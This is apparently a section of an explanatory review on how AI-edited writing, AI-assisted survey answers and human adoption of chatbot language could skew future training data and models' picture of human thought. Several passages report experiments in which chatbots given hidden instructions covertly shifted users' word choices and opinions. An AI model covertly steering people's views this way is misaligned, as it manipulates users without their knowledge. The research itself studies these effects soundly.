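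In the paper's test, the share of tokens above the editing threshold fell from 12.5% to 11.8% and then 11.1% over three generations. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion, the shares would add up to more than 100% by the eleventh generation, so the method would have to edit some tokens twice. Schaeffer and colleagues made a related criticism of a 2024 version of the paper. They noted that the paper's proof assumed the number of edits shrank by a fixed proportion each round, while the measured decline was slight.

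The factor of 2 is also too small, because one step in the proof treats the noise in the model's predictions as if it were the noise in the original labels. For example, if two measurements of the same quantity each have an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of 0.5σ². If the first measurement is replaced with this average plus fresh noise of variance σ², and the second is then replaced with the new average plus fresh noise of the same variance, the final average has a variance of about 1.34σ². That is 2.7 times the starting value, although each measurement changed only once. The main conclusion still holds, since the error must stop growing when there are no unedited points left.

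The web may meet the assumption better than the paper's procedure does. Most authors probably edit a page before publishing it, then leave it alone and start their next page from a new draft. But if people repeatedly paste old pages into a chatbot to refresh them and delete the earlier versions, the web would move closer to replacement.

The kind of editing is a bigger difference. Zhu and colleagues designed their method to redraw words that the model already considers nearly certain and preserve the unexpected ones, which real AI editing often replaces. Colin's chatbot, for example, removed the mention of his hat but kept "sludge", a predictable word in a paragraph about sludge.

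They tested the opposite rule on biomedical text, redrawing tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less. The average score on five tests was 35.7, compared with 38.7 for the usual rule. This suggests that replacing unusual words does more harm, but the two versions also differed in how much text they changed. About 35% of the tokens had a probability below 0.1, and a new draw would replace nearly all of them. A fairer test would change the same number of words under both rules.

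### Training on rephrased pages

Developers make rephrased data by having a model rewrite human web text for training. This data resembles AI-edited text more closely than token-edited data does, because the model can change whole sentences while keeping the page's information.

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters rewrite Common Crawl pages as clear, well-structured prose like Wikipedia's or as a series of questions and answers. For comparison, the same model wrote new textbook chapters on topics found in web pages. The researchers measured how well models trained on each mixture predicted text from Wikipedia and 14 other sources.

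Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained only on ordinary pages, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. With large amounts of training data, models trained on a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone.

A finer search tested ten mixing ratios from 0% to 100%. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in the smaller experiments towards 30% in the larger ones. Small models did best with less than 5% textbook material, and the best share was somewhat higher in larger experiments.

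A stronger rewriting model didn't always help. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters produced better training data than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version's data was no better than the 8-billion version's, and it was consistently worse for Wikipedia-style rewriting. Pages polished by the best chatbots may therefore not be the most useful for training, though the researchers tested this only with a small model trained on 5 billion tokens.

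These results contradict the claim that any synthetic data makes a model worse. They conflict less with Zhu's mixture experiment, which used text generated from prompts. The starting material also differed, since Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, which leave much room for improvement, while Dolma includes books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Rewriting a messy product page may help a model in ways that rewriting a good essay does not.

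### Why deliberate rewriting is only a partial guide

The best share of rephrased text, about 30%, is close to the higher estimate of the share of English web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. This doesn't mean that the web already has a good mixture. If a third of ordinary pages contain such text and a developer adds enough rephrased data to make up 30% of the final corpus, about 53% of that corpus will contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. The developer would be aware of only the 30% they added.

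If something goes wrong, a developer who rephrased web pages can go back to the originals, but not to the unpublished drafts of pages like Colin's. The developer rephrases text to train a better model, while authors may want to sound professional, hide their poor spelling or please an employer. Each author can reject a change, but has no reason to consider how it affects a training corpus.

Kang and colleagues studied a single round of training, so their results can't show whether rewriting is safe when later models learn from the rewritten pages and then edit new ones. They also judged the models mainly by average prediction error. Rewriting could lower this average by making common facts clearer, but still make a minority's way of writing harder to predict. To check for this, researchers would have to measure the error separately for unusual words, dialects and opinions.

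None of these experiments trains a model on text that people edited with AI for their own reasons and then published. A direct test would need many authors' drafts and the published versions. Researchers could train one model on the drafts and an otherwise identical model on the published versions, then test both on unaided writing by other people. AI companies have many of the drafts in their chat records, but would need the authors' permission to use them and a way to match them to published pages.

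## What happens when people's own writing and views shift as well?

New human drafts limit how far AI editing can move a training corpus, but only while people's own writing stays the same. If people also start to write or think more like the models, each new model learns from drafts that have already shifted towards earlier models, and the shift can keep growing. Experiments show that people pick up words and opinions from AI, at least for a short time. But people also avoid some words once they recognise them as signs of AI, so some habits can shift towards the models while others shift away.

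### An example with invented numbers

Suppose every text has a position on a scale from blunt (negative) to diplomatic (positive). People's drafts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each generation, a developer trains a model only on the latest texts. The model's position is the mean of those texts plus a push, b = 1, from the later training that makes chatbots polite. The model then edits a share a = 0.5 of the new drafts, moving each a fraction L = 0.4 of the way towards its position.

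The first model learns from unaided drafts, so its position is 1. If Colin's radiator post starts at −1, the edit moves it to −0.2. The edited half of the texts now has a mean of 0.4 and the unedited half still has a mean of 0, so the new corpus has a mean of 0.2. In general:

new corpus mean = aL × (old corpus mean + b)

The mean stops changing when the old and new values are equal:

final corpus mean = aLb ÷ (1 − aL) = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

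The corpus also becomes less varied. The unedited half has a variance of 1. Editing brings drafts 40% closer together, so the edited half has a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, around a mean that settles at 0.5. The variance of the whole corpus is the average of these two variances plus a term for the distance between the two means:

corpus variance = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.74

This shift lasts as long as people keep using AI in this way, but the mean never passes 0.25.

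Now suppose that writers' own drafts also move 10% of the way towards the corpus in each generation. After years of reading his edited posts, Colin might type "usually sludge" himself. The drafts and the corpus eventually move at the same speed, d per generation, with the corpus slightly ahead. Each model has learned from the previous corpus, which was d further back, so its effective push is 1 − d and the corpus leads the drafts by 0.25 × (1 − d). Writers make up 10% of that lead:

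d = 0.1 × 0.25 × (1 − d), which gives d ≈ 0.024

| Generation | Corpus mean if drafts never change | Average draft if writers shift | Corpus mean if writers shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.43 |

The drift in the example never stops, but it is slow. The average draft takes more than 40 generations to move by one standard deviation.

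### Which assumptions matter most?

The drift has no limit only because each model is one unit beyond its training data, however far that data has already moved. If later training instead aimed at a fixed style at position 1, the average draft would approach 1 without passing it, getting halfway in about 34 generations. Real training may mix fixed and moving targets. A written guideline about tone stays the same until someone rewrites it, but the people who rate a chatbot's answers may get used to diplomatic writing and come to expect more of it.

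The example also leaves out influences that pull real writers back, such as reading old books and talking to neighbours. If these moved drafts just 5% of the way back to 0 in each generation, the average draft would settle at 0.5.

The amount of editing mainly affects the speed of the drift. If AI edited 90% of texts and moved each one 80% of the way, the drift would be about 0.20 per generation, eight times as fast. Keeping old pages in the corpus would slow it.

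Finally, the example assumes that people's drafts stay as varied as before. If every writer moved 10% closer to the corpus mean each generation, the standard deviation of the drafts would fall by 10% each generation too. Unless new writers and experiences added variety, it would halve in about seven generations, before the average draft had moved by even 0.2. A loss of variety could therefore become serious long before a shift in the average does.

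### Where does a chain of learners end up?

Research on language evolution gives some reason to expect a limit. In iterated learning, each learner studies the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. In theory, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' own built-in biases, whatever it started from. This corresponds to the fixed style in the example.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether the theory also describes language models. They had two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, generate 50,000 passages per generation for ten generations. In each generation they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest passages, so any decline came from the data.

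One measure was how systematically the form of a sentence matched its meaning. For example, a sentence about someone giving a friend a book and one about a teacher giving a pupil a prize describe similar events, so a systematic language would give them the same structure. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting from artificially regular text gave a similar pattern, so the early rise was not just the removal of irregularities from the original text. A developer who checked only the first few generations could mistake the early rise for a lasting improvement.

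The score held up only when a larger model selected the 70% of passages that did best on tests of whether a reader could recover and summarise the content. Keeping a random 70% did not sustain it. People make a similar selection when they rewrite a sentence that a friend didn't understand. But the experiment involved no people, so it can't show whether ordinary communication would protect language in the same way. Selecting for clarity may also do little to preserve unusual views or local expressions.

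### Do people pick up words from chatbots?

Speech is better evidence than writing that people's own language has changed, because a chatbot can put a word into an article without the author adopting it. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks. Words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, so a chatbot may have supplied some of the words.

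To reduce this problem, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation up to April 2026, after a classifier removed episodes that sounded scripted. To find the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had GPT models edit human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. They then estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

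Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The excess was 31% in business podcasts and only 9% in a sample from all categories, while use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no similar rise.

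Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one synonym over another, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its word choice.

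Random assignment makes this good evidence that people copy a chatbot's words without noticing. It is weaker evidence of how long they keep using those words, because the test came minutes after the game. "Mug" and "cup" also work equally well for most purposes, and people may be slower to give up an expression they care about.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer independent enough of AI to keep training data from drifting. Their evidence supports this for a few dozen words, but human language that shifts slightly can still limit the drift if something also pulls it back. They also found that the words ChatGPT tends not to use did not become rarer in speech. People seem to have added some of the words it uses often without dropping their own expressions, which is mildly reassuring for phrases like Colin's "black as your hat".

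### Can a writing assistant change its user's opinion?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested this before most people had used a chatbot. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), they had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

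People with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its position. The effect was largest among those who finished quickly, so convenience explains part of it, but it was also clear among people who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant was favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by an average of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

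A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain all of the shift.

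About 30% of people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too. A published page can therefore reflect an assistant's influence even if its author typed every word. However, this group was self-selected, so comparing it with people who wrote alone gives weaker evidence than the main result.

The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's didn't change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of people who had AI support found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

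The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", the co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they made people less likely to copy a biased AI's mistakes when later classifying items alone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to a version of ChatGPT that tried to change their minds about economic policy, and it was less persuasive to those who had read that it was biased towards the other party. Bias is harder to notice in an accepted suggestion than in a chatbot that argues openly, because the suggestion becomes part of the writer's own sentence.

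People can also pick up an AI's bias without writing anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their minds in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased.

Jakesch and colleagues found a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, eight times the drift per generation in the invented example. But they measured it soon after the writing task, and neither their study nor Williams-Ceci's shows whether such shifts last for weeks. If an eighth of the shift lasted, it would about equal the drift per generation.

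The researchers also deliberately gave their assistants a strong opinion. Ordinary chatbots often avoid taking sides, as in the neutral essays about money that Abdulhai and colleagues studied. A chatbot that pulled everyone towards the middle would leave the average opinion unchanged but make strong views rarer. In the example, setting the push to 0 keeps the corpus mean at 0, but the variance still falls, to 0.68.

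### Could everyone become certain of something false?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback between people and AI could entrench false beliefs. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each keeps taking measurements that contain random errors. The AI also learns from the people's estimates, and the people learn from the AI's. The people treat the AI as an independent source, even though its estimates are partly based on their own evidence, so they count that evidence twice.

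Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Trust here means the weight one party gives to another's stated certainty, where 1 is the weight it gives its own. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, multiplying the number of people by the two trust values gives 4, so any certainty that passes from the people to the AI and back returns four times as large. It soon outweighs all new measurements, and everyone becomes sure of a number that early errors favoured. With a trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the certainty shrinks on each round trip and the group finds the right answer.

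Even a chatbot with a billion users may not pass this threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If an AI with 100 users did the same, giving each a weight of 1/100, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. They might do so on a subject they know nothing about, but Colin is unlikely to trust an AI more than himself about radiators.

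Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held views on four controversial questions from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. The agents' views converged near one end of the scale on all four questions. The same model played the agents and the authority, and neither received new evidence, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

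The researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between real users and OpenAI's models, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

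Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell. A new version of a chatbot can change what people ask by answering differently, even if it has learned nothing new from its users. People's messages also reflect their beliefs imperfectly. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that lock-in has begun, though it describes precisely how lock-in could happen.

### Do writers avoid sounding like AI?

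Some habits of AI writing became less common after people learned to recognise them. Geng and Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after researchers pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", which had drawn less attention, kept spreading. They suggest that authors had begun to choose or revise AI output more carefully. In an otherwise inconclusive experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants also became wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

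Changes in the models could explain the same decline. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Of 17 typical AI words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level by 2026. The researchers doubt that authors were avoiding the words, because some fell sharply and others didn't. They think newer models stopped producing some of them. The trends they measured in formality and variety did not reverse in 2026, which suggests that authors were still using AI.

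The same doubt applies to *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025), which uses a measure based on how predictable texts are to language models. This measure moved towards the models' style by 23% in social media posts and 15% in formal writing in early 2023, then fell by 18% and 12% from those peaks, which left both kinds of text within about 1% of where they started. The researchers attribute the reversal to people avoiding a style that had become embarrassing, but a change of models could have had a similar effect.

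Podcasts provide better evidence of avoidance, because models don't edit spontaneous speech. In Yakura and colleagues' sample of podcasts from all categories, "delve" eventually fell to 35% below its expected level, though the confidence interval is wide (7% to 57% below). If models had merely stopped promoting the word, its use should have returned to normal. People might have copied newer models, which use "delve" less than humans do, but the other words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so deliberate avoidance is the more likely explanation.

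Even a well-known sign of AI writing can keep spreading. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have also stayed common in podcasts. When people avoid the few habits they notice, they probably slow or reverse the drift in those habits without affecting the others.

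It may also make writing less varied. For a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), 105 native English speakers edited news articles written by GPT-5.2 to make them sound more human. They worked in 21 chains of five, each person editing the previous person's version. Before starting, each participant after the first in a chain saw two examples of GPT-5.2 imitating the previous person's edits, as if the AI had learned from them.

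A chain was to stop if two people in a row felt they had failed to make the text sound more human. No chain stopped, although four of the five individual failures came in the last two rounds. By their own judgment, people could keep finding ways to sound different, but no outside readers judged the results.

Many participants chose simpler words and shorter sentences. A standard measure of vocabulary variety fell by about ten points per round, from starting values mostly between 115 and 290. It also fell when Mezeklieva combined all the texts from each round, so differences between participants' word choices did not offset the loss. If many writers reacted to AI in this way, a corpus could lose variety even in pages that no AI had edited. But every chain had the same task, and no comparison group edited for another purpose, so five rounds of editing might have simplified the articles anyway.

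## What would future models learn about human thought from such text?

Future models would probably learn to represent people as more confident, fluent and alike than they are. Researchers have measured these changes in AI-assisted text, but nobody has trained a model on such text and then tested how it represents people, so the effect on future models is an inference. Such an error would matter most to those who use models to stand in for the public or to learn what people value.

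### How a true byline becomes a false label

In pretraining, a model learns which words tend to follow particular cues, including anything on the page about its author, place, date and genre. From many pages like Colin's, it learns how a retired plumber sounds in a blog post from 2026. If AI helped write some of those pages, no label distinguishes them, so the model learns the mixture as the way plumbers write. Its predictions would match what plumbers publish but not how they write without help. This error does damage when someone uses the predictions to learn about plumbers.

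AI-assisted text ties a chatbot's habits to the occupations, towns and ages of real people. A website written entirely by a chatbot does less damage of this kind because it seldom contains a real person's details.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a training method that puts each page's web address before its text. Adding a suitable address to a prompt can then steer the model's output. The addresses help mainly by grouping pages from the same source, so a model trained this way on Colin's edited posts would learn the chatbot's style as the style of Colin's site.

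### Four possible distortions

| Possible distortion | In AI-assisted text | In models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of opinion | Measured, but the direction is disputed | Inferred |
| Range of views | Measured | Inferred |
| Link between style and background | Measured | Inferred |
| Signs of doubt and revision | Confidence measured, revision conjectured | Conjectured |

A simple example shows how the balance of opinion could shift. Suppose 10% of writers on some question are neutral, half of all writers use AI, and AI use raises neutrality by 70%. Then 17% of the AI users' texts are neutral, and the corpus as a whole shows:

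0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 17% = 13.5%

A model trained on this corpus would overestimate the share of people who are neutral by about a third. The 70% figure comes from one small essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues and applies only to its 27 heavy users, about half of those who had a chatbot. If only half of the AI users in the example wrote like those heavy users, and the rest were no more neutral than people who didn't use AI, the neutral share of the corpus would be 11.75%.

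*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a shift in the opposite direction. For each of three political proposals, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their view. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the first paragraph, and the participant could edit it. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved, and judged the writers of the AI-assisted versions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

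Both results may be right. The British writers had already stated an opinion before the model wrote arguments for it, while the essay writers could ask a chatbot for ideas before making up their minds. AI help may make a text more neutral if the writer is undecided, but more partisan if the writer already has an opinion.

An average could easily hide the second effect. Suppose 60% of writers support a proposal and score 70 out of 100 on average, while the other 40% score 30. If AI moves both groups 4 points away from the middle, the overall average rises only from 54 to 54.8, but the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 48.

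Some published opinion writing already has this kind of help. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), an audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues, found signs of AI in 4.6% of opinion pieces published by three reputable newspapers between June and September 2025. That was 6.4 times the rate for news articles at the same papers. The detector classified 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces as a mixture of human and AI writing.

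The range of views can narrow even when each text mentions more themes. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They suspected 46 of 199 participants of using AI, because of how they had copied and pasted text or because they admitted it. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, these 46 typically mentioned four themes, while the others mentioned one. But the 46 participants' answers were much more alike in meaning, and only 11% of them wanted their data deleted, compared with 30% of the others. A model trained on such answers would learn that each person has many concerns and that most people have the same ones.

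The survey also asked whom people would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. Someone who kept all 199 answers would conclude that 8.5% of people, rather than 0.7%, want to have dinner with a scientist.

AI may not explain all of this difference. By the paper's figures, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 were on Prolific, so comparing the two groups is almost the same as comparing the two websites. The suspected users also did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), which suggests that many of them were paying little attention.

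Sourati and colleagues found that AI editing removes some clues to a writer's background. It also adds misleading ones. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the odds that readers placed a writer in a more educated group were 5.3 times as high for AI-assisted paragraphs, and the odds that the writer seemed to be a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If a reader saw a 30% chance that the unaided writer had a degree, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise it to about 69%.

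AI-assisted text in training data could affect chatbots that adapt to their users. A model trained on older text has learned that polished writing often comes from educated people, so it may give too advanced an answer to someone who pastes in an AI-edited message. A model trained on many AI-assisted pages whose authors' backgrounds are known would learn that polish is weak evidence of education. It would then rely less on polish even for people who write without AI, for whom it is still a useful clue.

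There is less evidence about doubt and revision. Readers found the AI-assisted writers more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, and very slightly less open to changing their minds. But AI can also add doubt, as when it changed Colin's "sludge" to "usually sludge". The same edit removed his admission that for years he had reached for the bleed key first, which was the only sign in the post that he had ever been wrong.

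If AI editing removes many admissions of error, later models may learn less about how people discover their mistakes. This is conjecture, as no study seems to have counted such admissions before and after AI editing. Human editors cut them too, and forum threads in which people correct one another may supply plenty of examples.

### AI use by crowd workers and survey respondents

Web pages are only one source of human data. Dolezal and colleagues expect later stages of training to avoid most of the problem, because developers use newly produced data for them. This expectation holds only if the people who supply the new data don't use AI to produce it.

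In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is an obvious use for a chatbot, so the estimate may not apply to other tasks.

Some people use language models even to give their opinions in surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. They also compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with AI-generated ones. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. An analyst could therefore mistake AI use for a fall in prejudice.

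Newer figures depend heavily on where researchers recruit. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for suspected AI use. They could not confirm who had used AI. None of their 150 Prolific participants admitted it, although five copied and pasted text in ways that looked suspicious, so self-reports like those behind the 34% figure can miss some users. Asking participants not to use AI may help, since none of the 50 people who were asked were flagged. However, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of workers used a model after being asked not to. It also reports obvious signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory.

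Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves seem to be much rarer. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study from April 2026 flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, but 16% of another 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool.

This low figure is compatible with the higher ones because it measures something different. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get AI help with their answers from programs that answer alone, and argue that warnings about "AI contamination" have confused the two. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is useful here. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer passes a check for automated programs, and the answer enters the data as a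 human opinion.

Carefully recruited panels give people less reason to cheat. Members of Pew Research Center's panel can't open several accounts, and they take fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies survey language models instead of people. They describe a person by traits such as age, race and political party, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this for thousands of profiles. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys.

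Simulated survey respondents have mostly done badly in recent tests. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

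In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns used AI to simulate survey responses. The simulated results were within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. They published the results through Verasight, a survey firm that would lose business if AI could replace human respondents. The pattern still makes sense, since a model can learn the answer to a much-polled question from news reports about the polls.

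Simulated people also agree with one another too much. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), GPT-4 and a large Llama model answered a question about abortion as members of many demographic subgroups. In 80% of the subgroups, more than 95% of the simulated people gave the same answer, while real members disagreed far more.

AI-assisted text probably didn't cause these faults, because GPT-4 learned mostly from text older than ChatGPT. It could make them worse by giving later models even fewer examples of disagreement within a group. It could also hide them, because researchers judge a simulation by comparing it with participants' answers, and chatbots may now write some of those. A simulation in which 8% of people chose dinner with a scientist would look accurate compared with all 199 of Xu and Malkin's participants, but not compared with the 153 who probably wrote their own answers.

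Efforts to make simulated survey respondents more faithful to real people also rely on unaided human answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work that improved faithfulness by training models on survey data or basing each simulated person on a real interview. If chatbots wrote some of those answers, these methods would make the simulated respondents more like chatbots.

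### Learning values from ratings

Developers also use human judgements to decide how a chatbot should behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The chatbot's training then favours answers with high predicted scores. In the usual version, the reward model learns a difference in scores between answers A and B:

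score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a diplomatic one. The blunt answer scores 0.41 higher. Suppose also that 30% of the ratings come from people who ask another chatbot to choose, and it picks the diplomatic answer 90% of the time. The share of ratings favouring the blunt answer falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, and it scores 0.20 lower than the diplomatic one. Training would push the new chatbot towards diplomacy, although most people prefer bluntness.

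It is unclear how often raters do this. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, so the figures from Mechanical Turk are a poor guide. Professionals may have more to lose than Mechanical Turk workers if an employer catches them using a chatbot.

Ratings can be a poor record of values even when no AI is involved. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often express no real preference, and proposes checking whether a person's attitude is consistent. People without a settled view are probably also more likely to adopt a chatbot's view, so such checks could catch some AI-influenced ratings. They would miss the influence of a chatbot that always gave the same answer, because the resulting ratings would be consistent.

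### Does an author's approval make the text reliable?

Authors normally approve a text before they publish it, so it may be good evidence of their views even if a model chose the words. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI-assisted paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. In just over half of those cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

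The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but they accepted paragraphs that did so. When the researchers warned a new group about such effects, its members edited no more often and were just as likely to prefer the AI version.

In another experiment, software generated several AI paragraphs and selected the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases rather than 59%. The selected paragraphs seemed less clear and less confident, so writers may have wanted clarity and confidence and accepted the stronger opinion that came with them.

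An assistant can also help cause the author's approval, since Jakesch and colleagues found that biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes. The text may then match what the author now believes, but it is poor evidence of what they would have believed without the assistant.

The dispute is partly about what to compare AI-assisted text with. Abdulhai and colleagues think an assistant should produce what the person would have written with enough time and effort. But an unaided paragraph can also misrepresent its author. Someone who strongly supports a policy may write about it timidly, and the AI version may be closer to their actual view. Röttger and colleagues compare the unaided and AI versions with each other in their main results, so a more extreme AI version could be more accurate.

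The writers' ratings from 0 to 100 could help settle this by showing which paragraph gives readers a better idea of the author's stated opinion. For a stronger test, researchers could ask the writers again some weeks later, without showing them either paragraph. They could then train one model on the unaided paragraphs and another on the approved AI versions, and see which better predicted the later answers. Until then, an author's approval of an AI version is probably good evidence of which side they are on, since few people would overlook a reversed position, but weaker evidence of how strongly they hold that view.

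### Could a model allow for AI help?

A capable model might infer from a page's date and style that AI probably helped write it, and give the text less weight as evidence of human thought. Detectors such as EditLens find signs of AI editing from the text alone, so a much larger model could presumably learn to do the same. The corpus also contains plenty of older writing for comparison. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggests that a model can learn to give some sources more weight than others.

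But a model can recognise AI help without being able to undo it. In the opinion example, the general formula is:

observed share = true share × (1 + share using AI × relative increase)

With half of writers using AI, an observed 13.5% fits several histories equally well:

| True neutral share | Increase in neutrality caused by AI |
|---|---|
| 13.5% | None |
| 10% | 70% |
| 9% | 100% |

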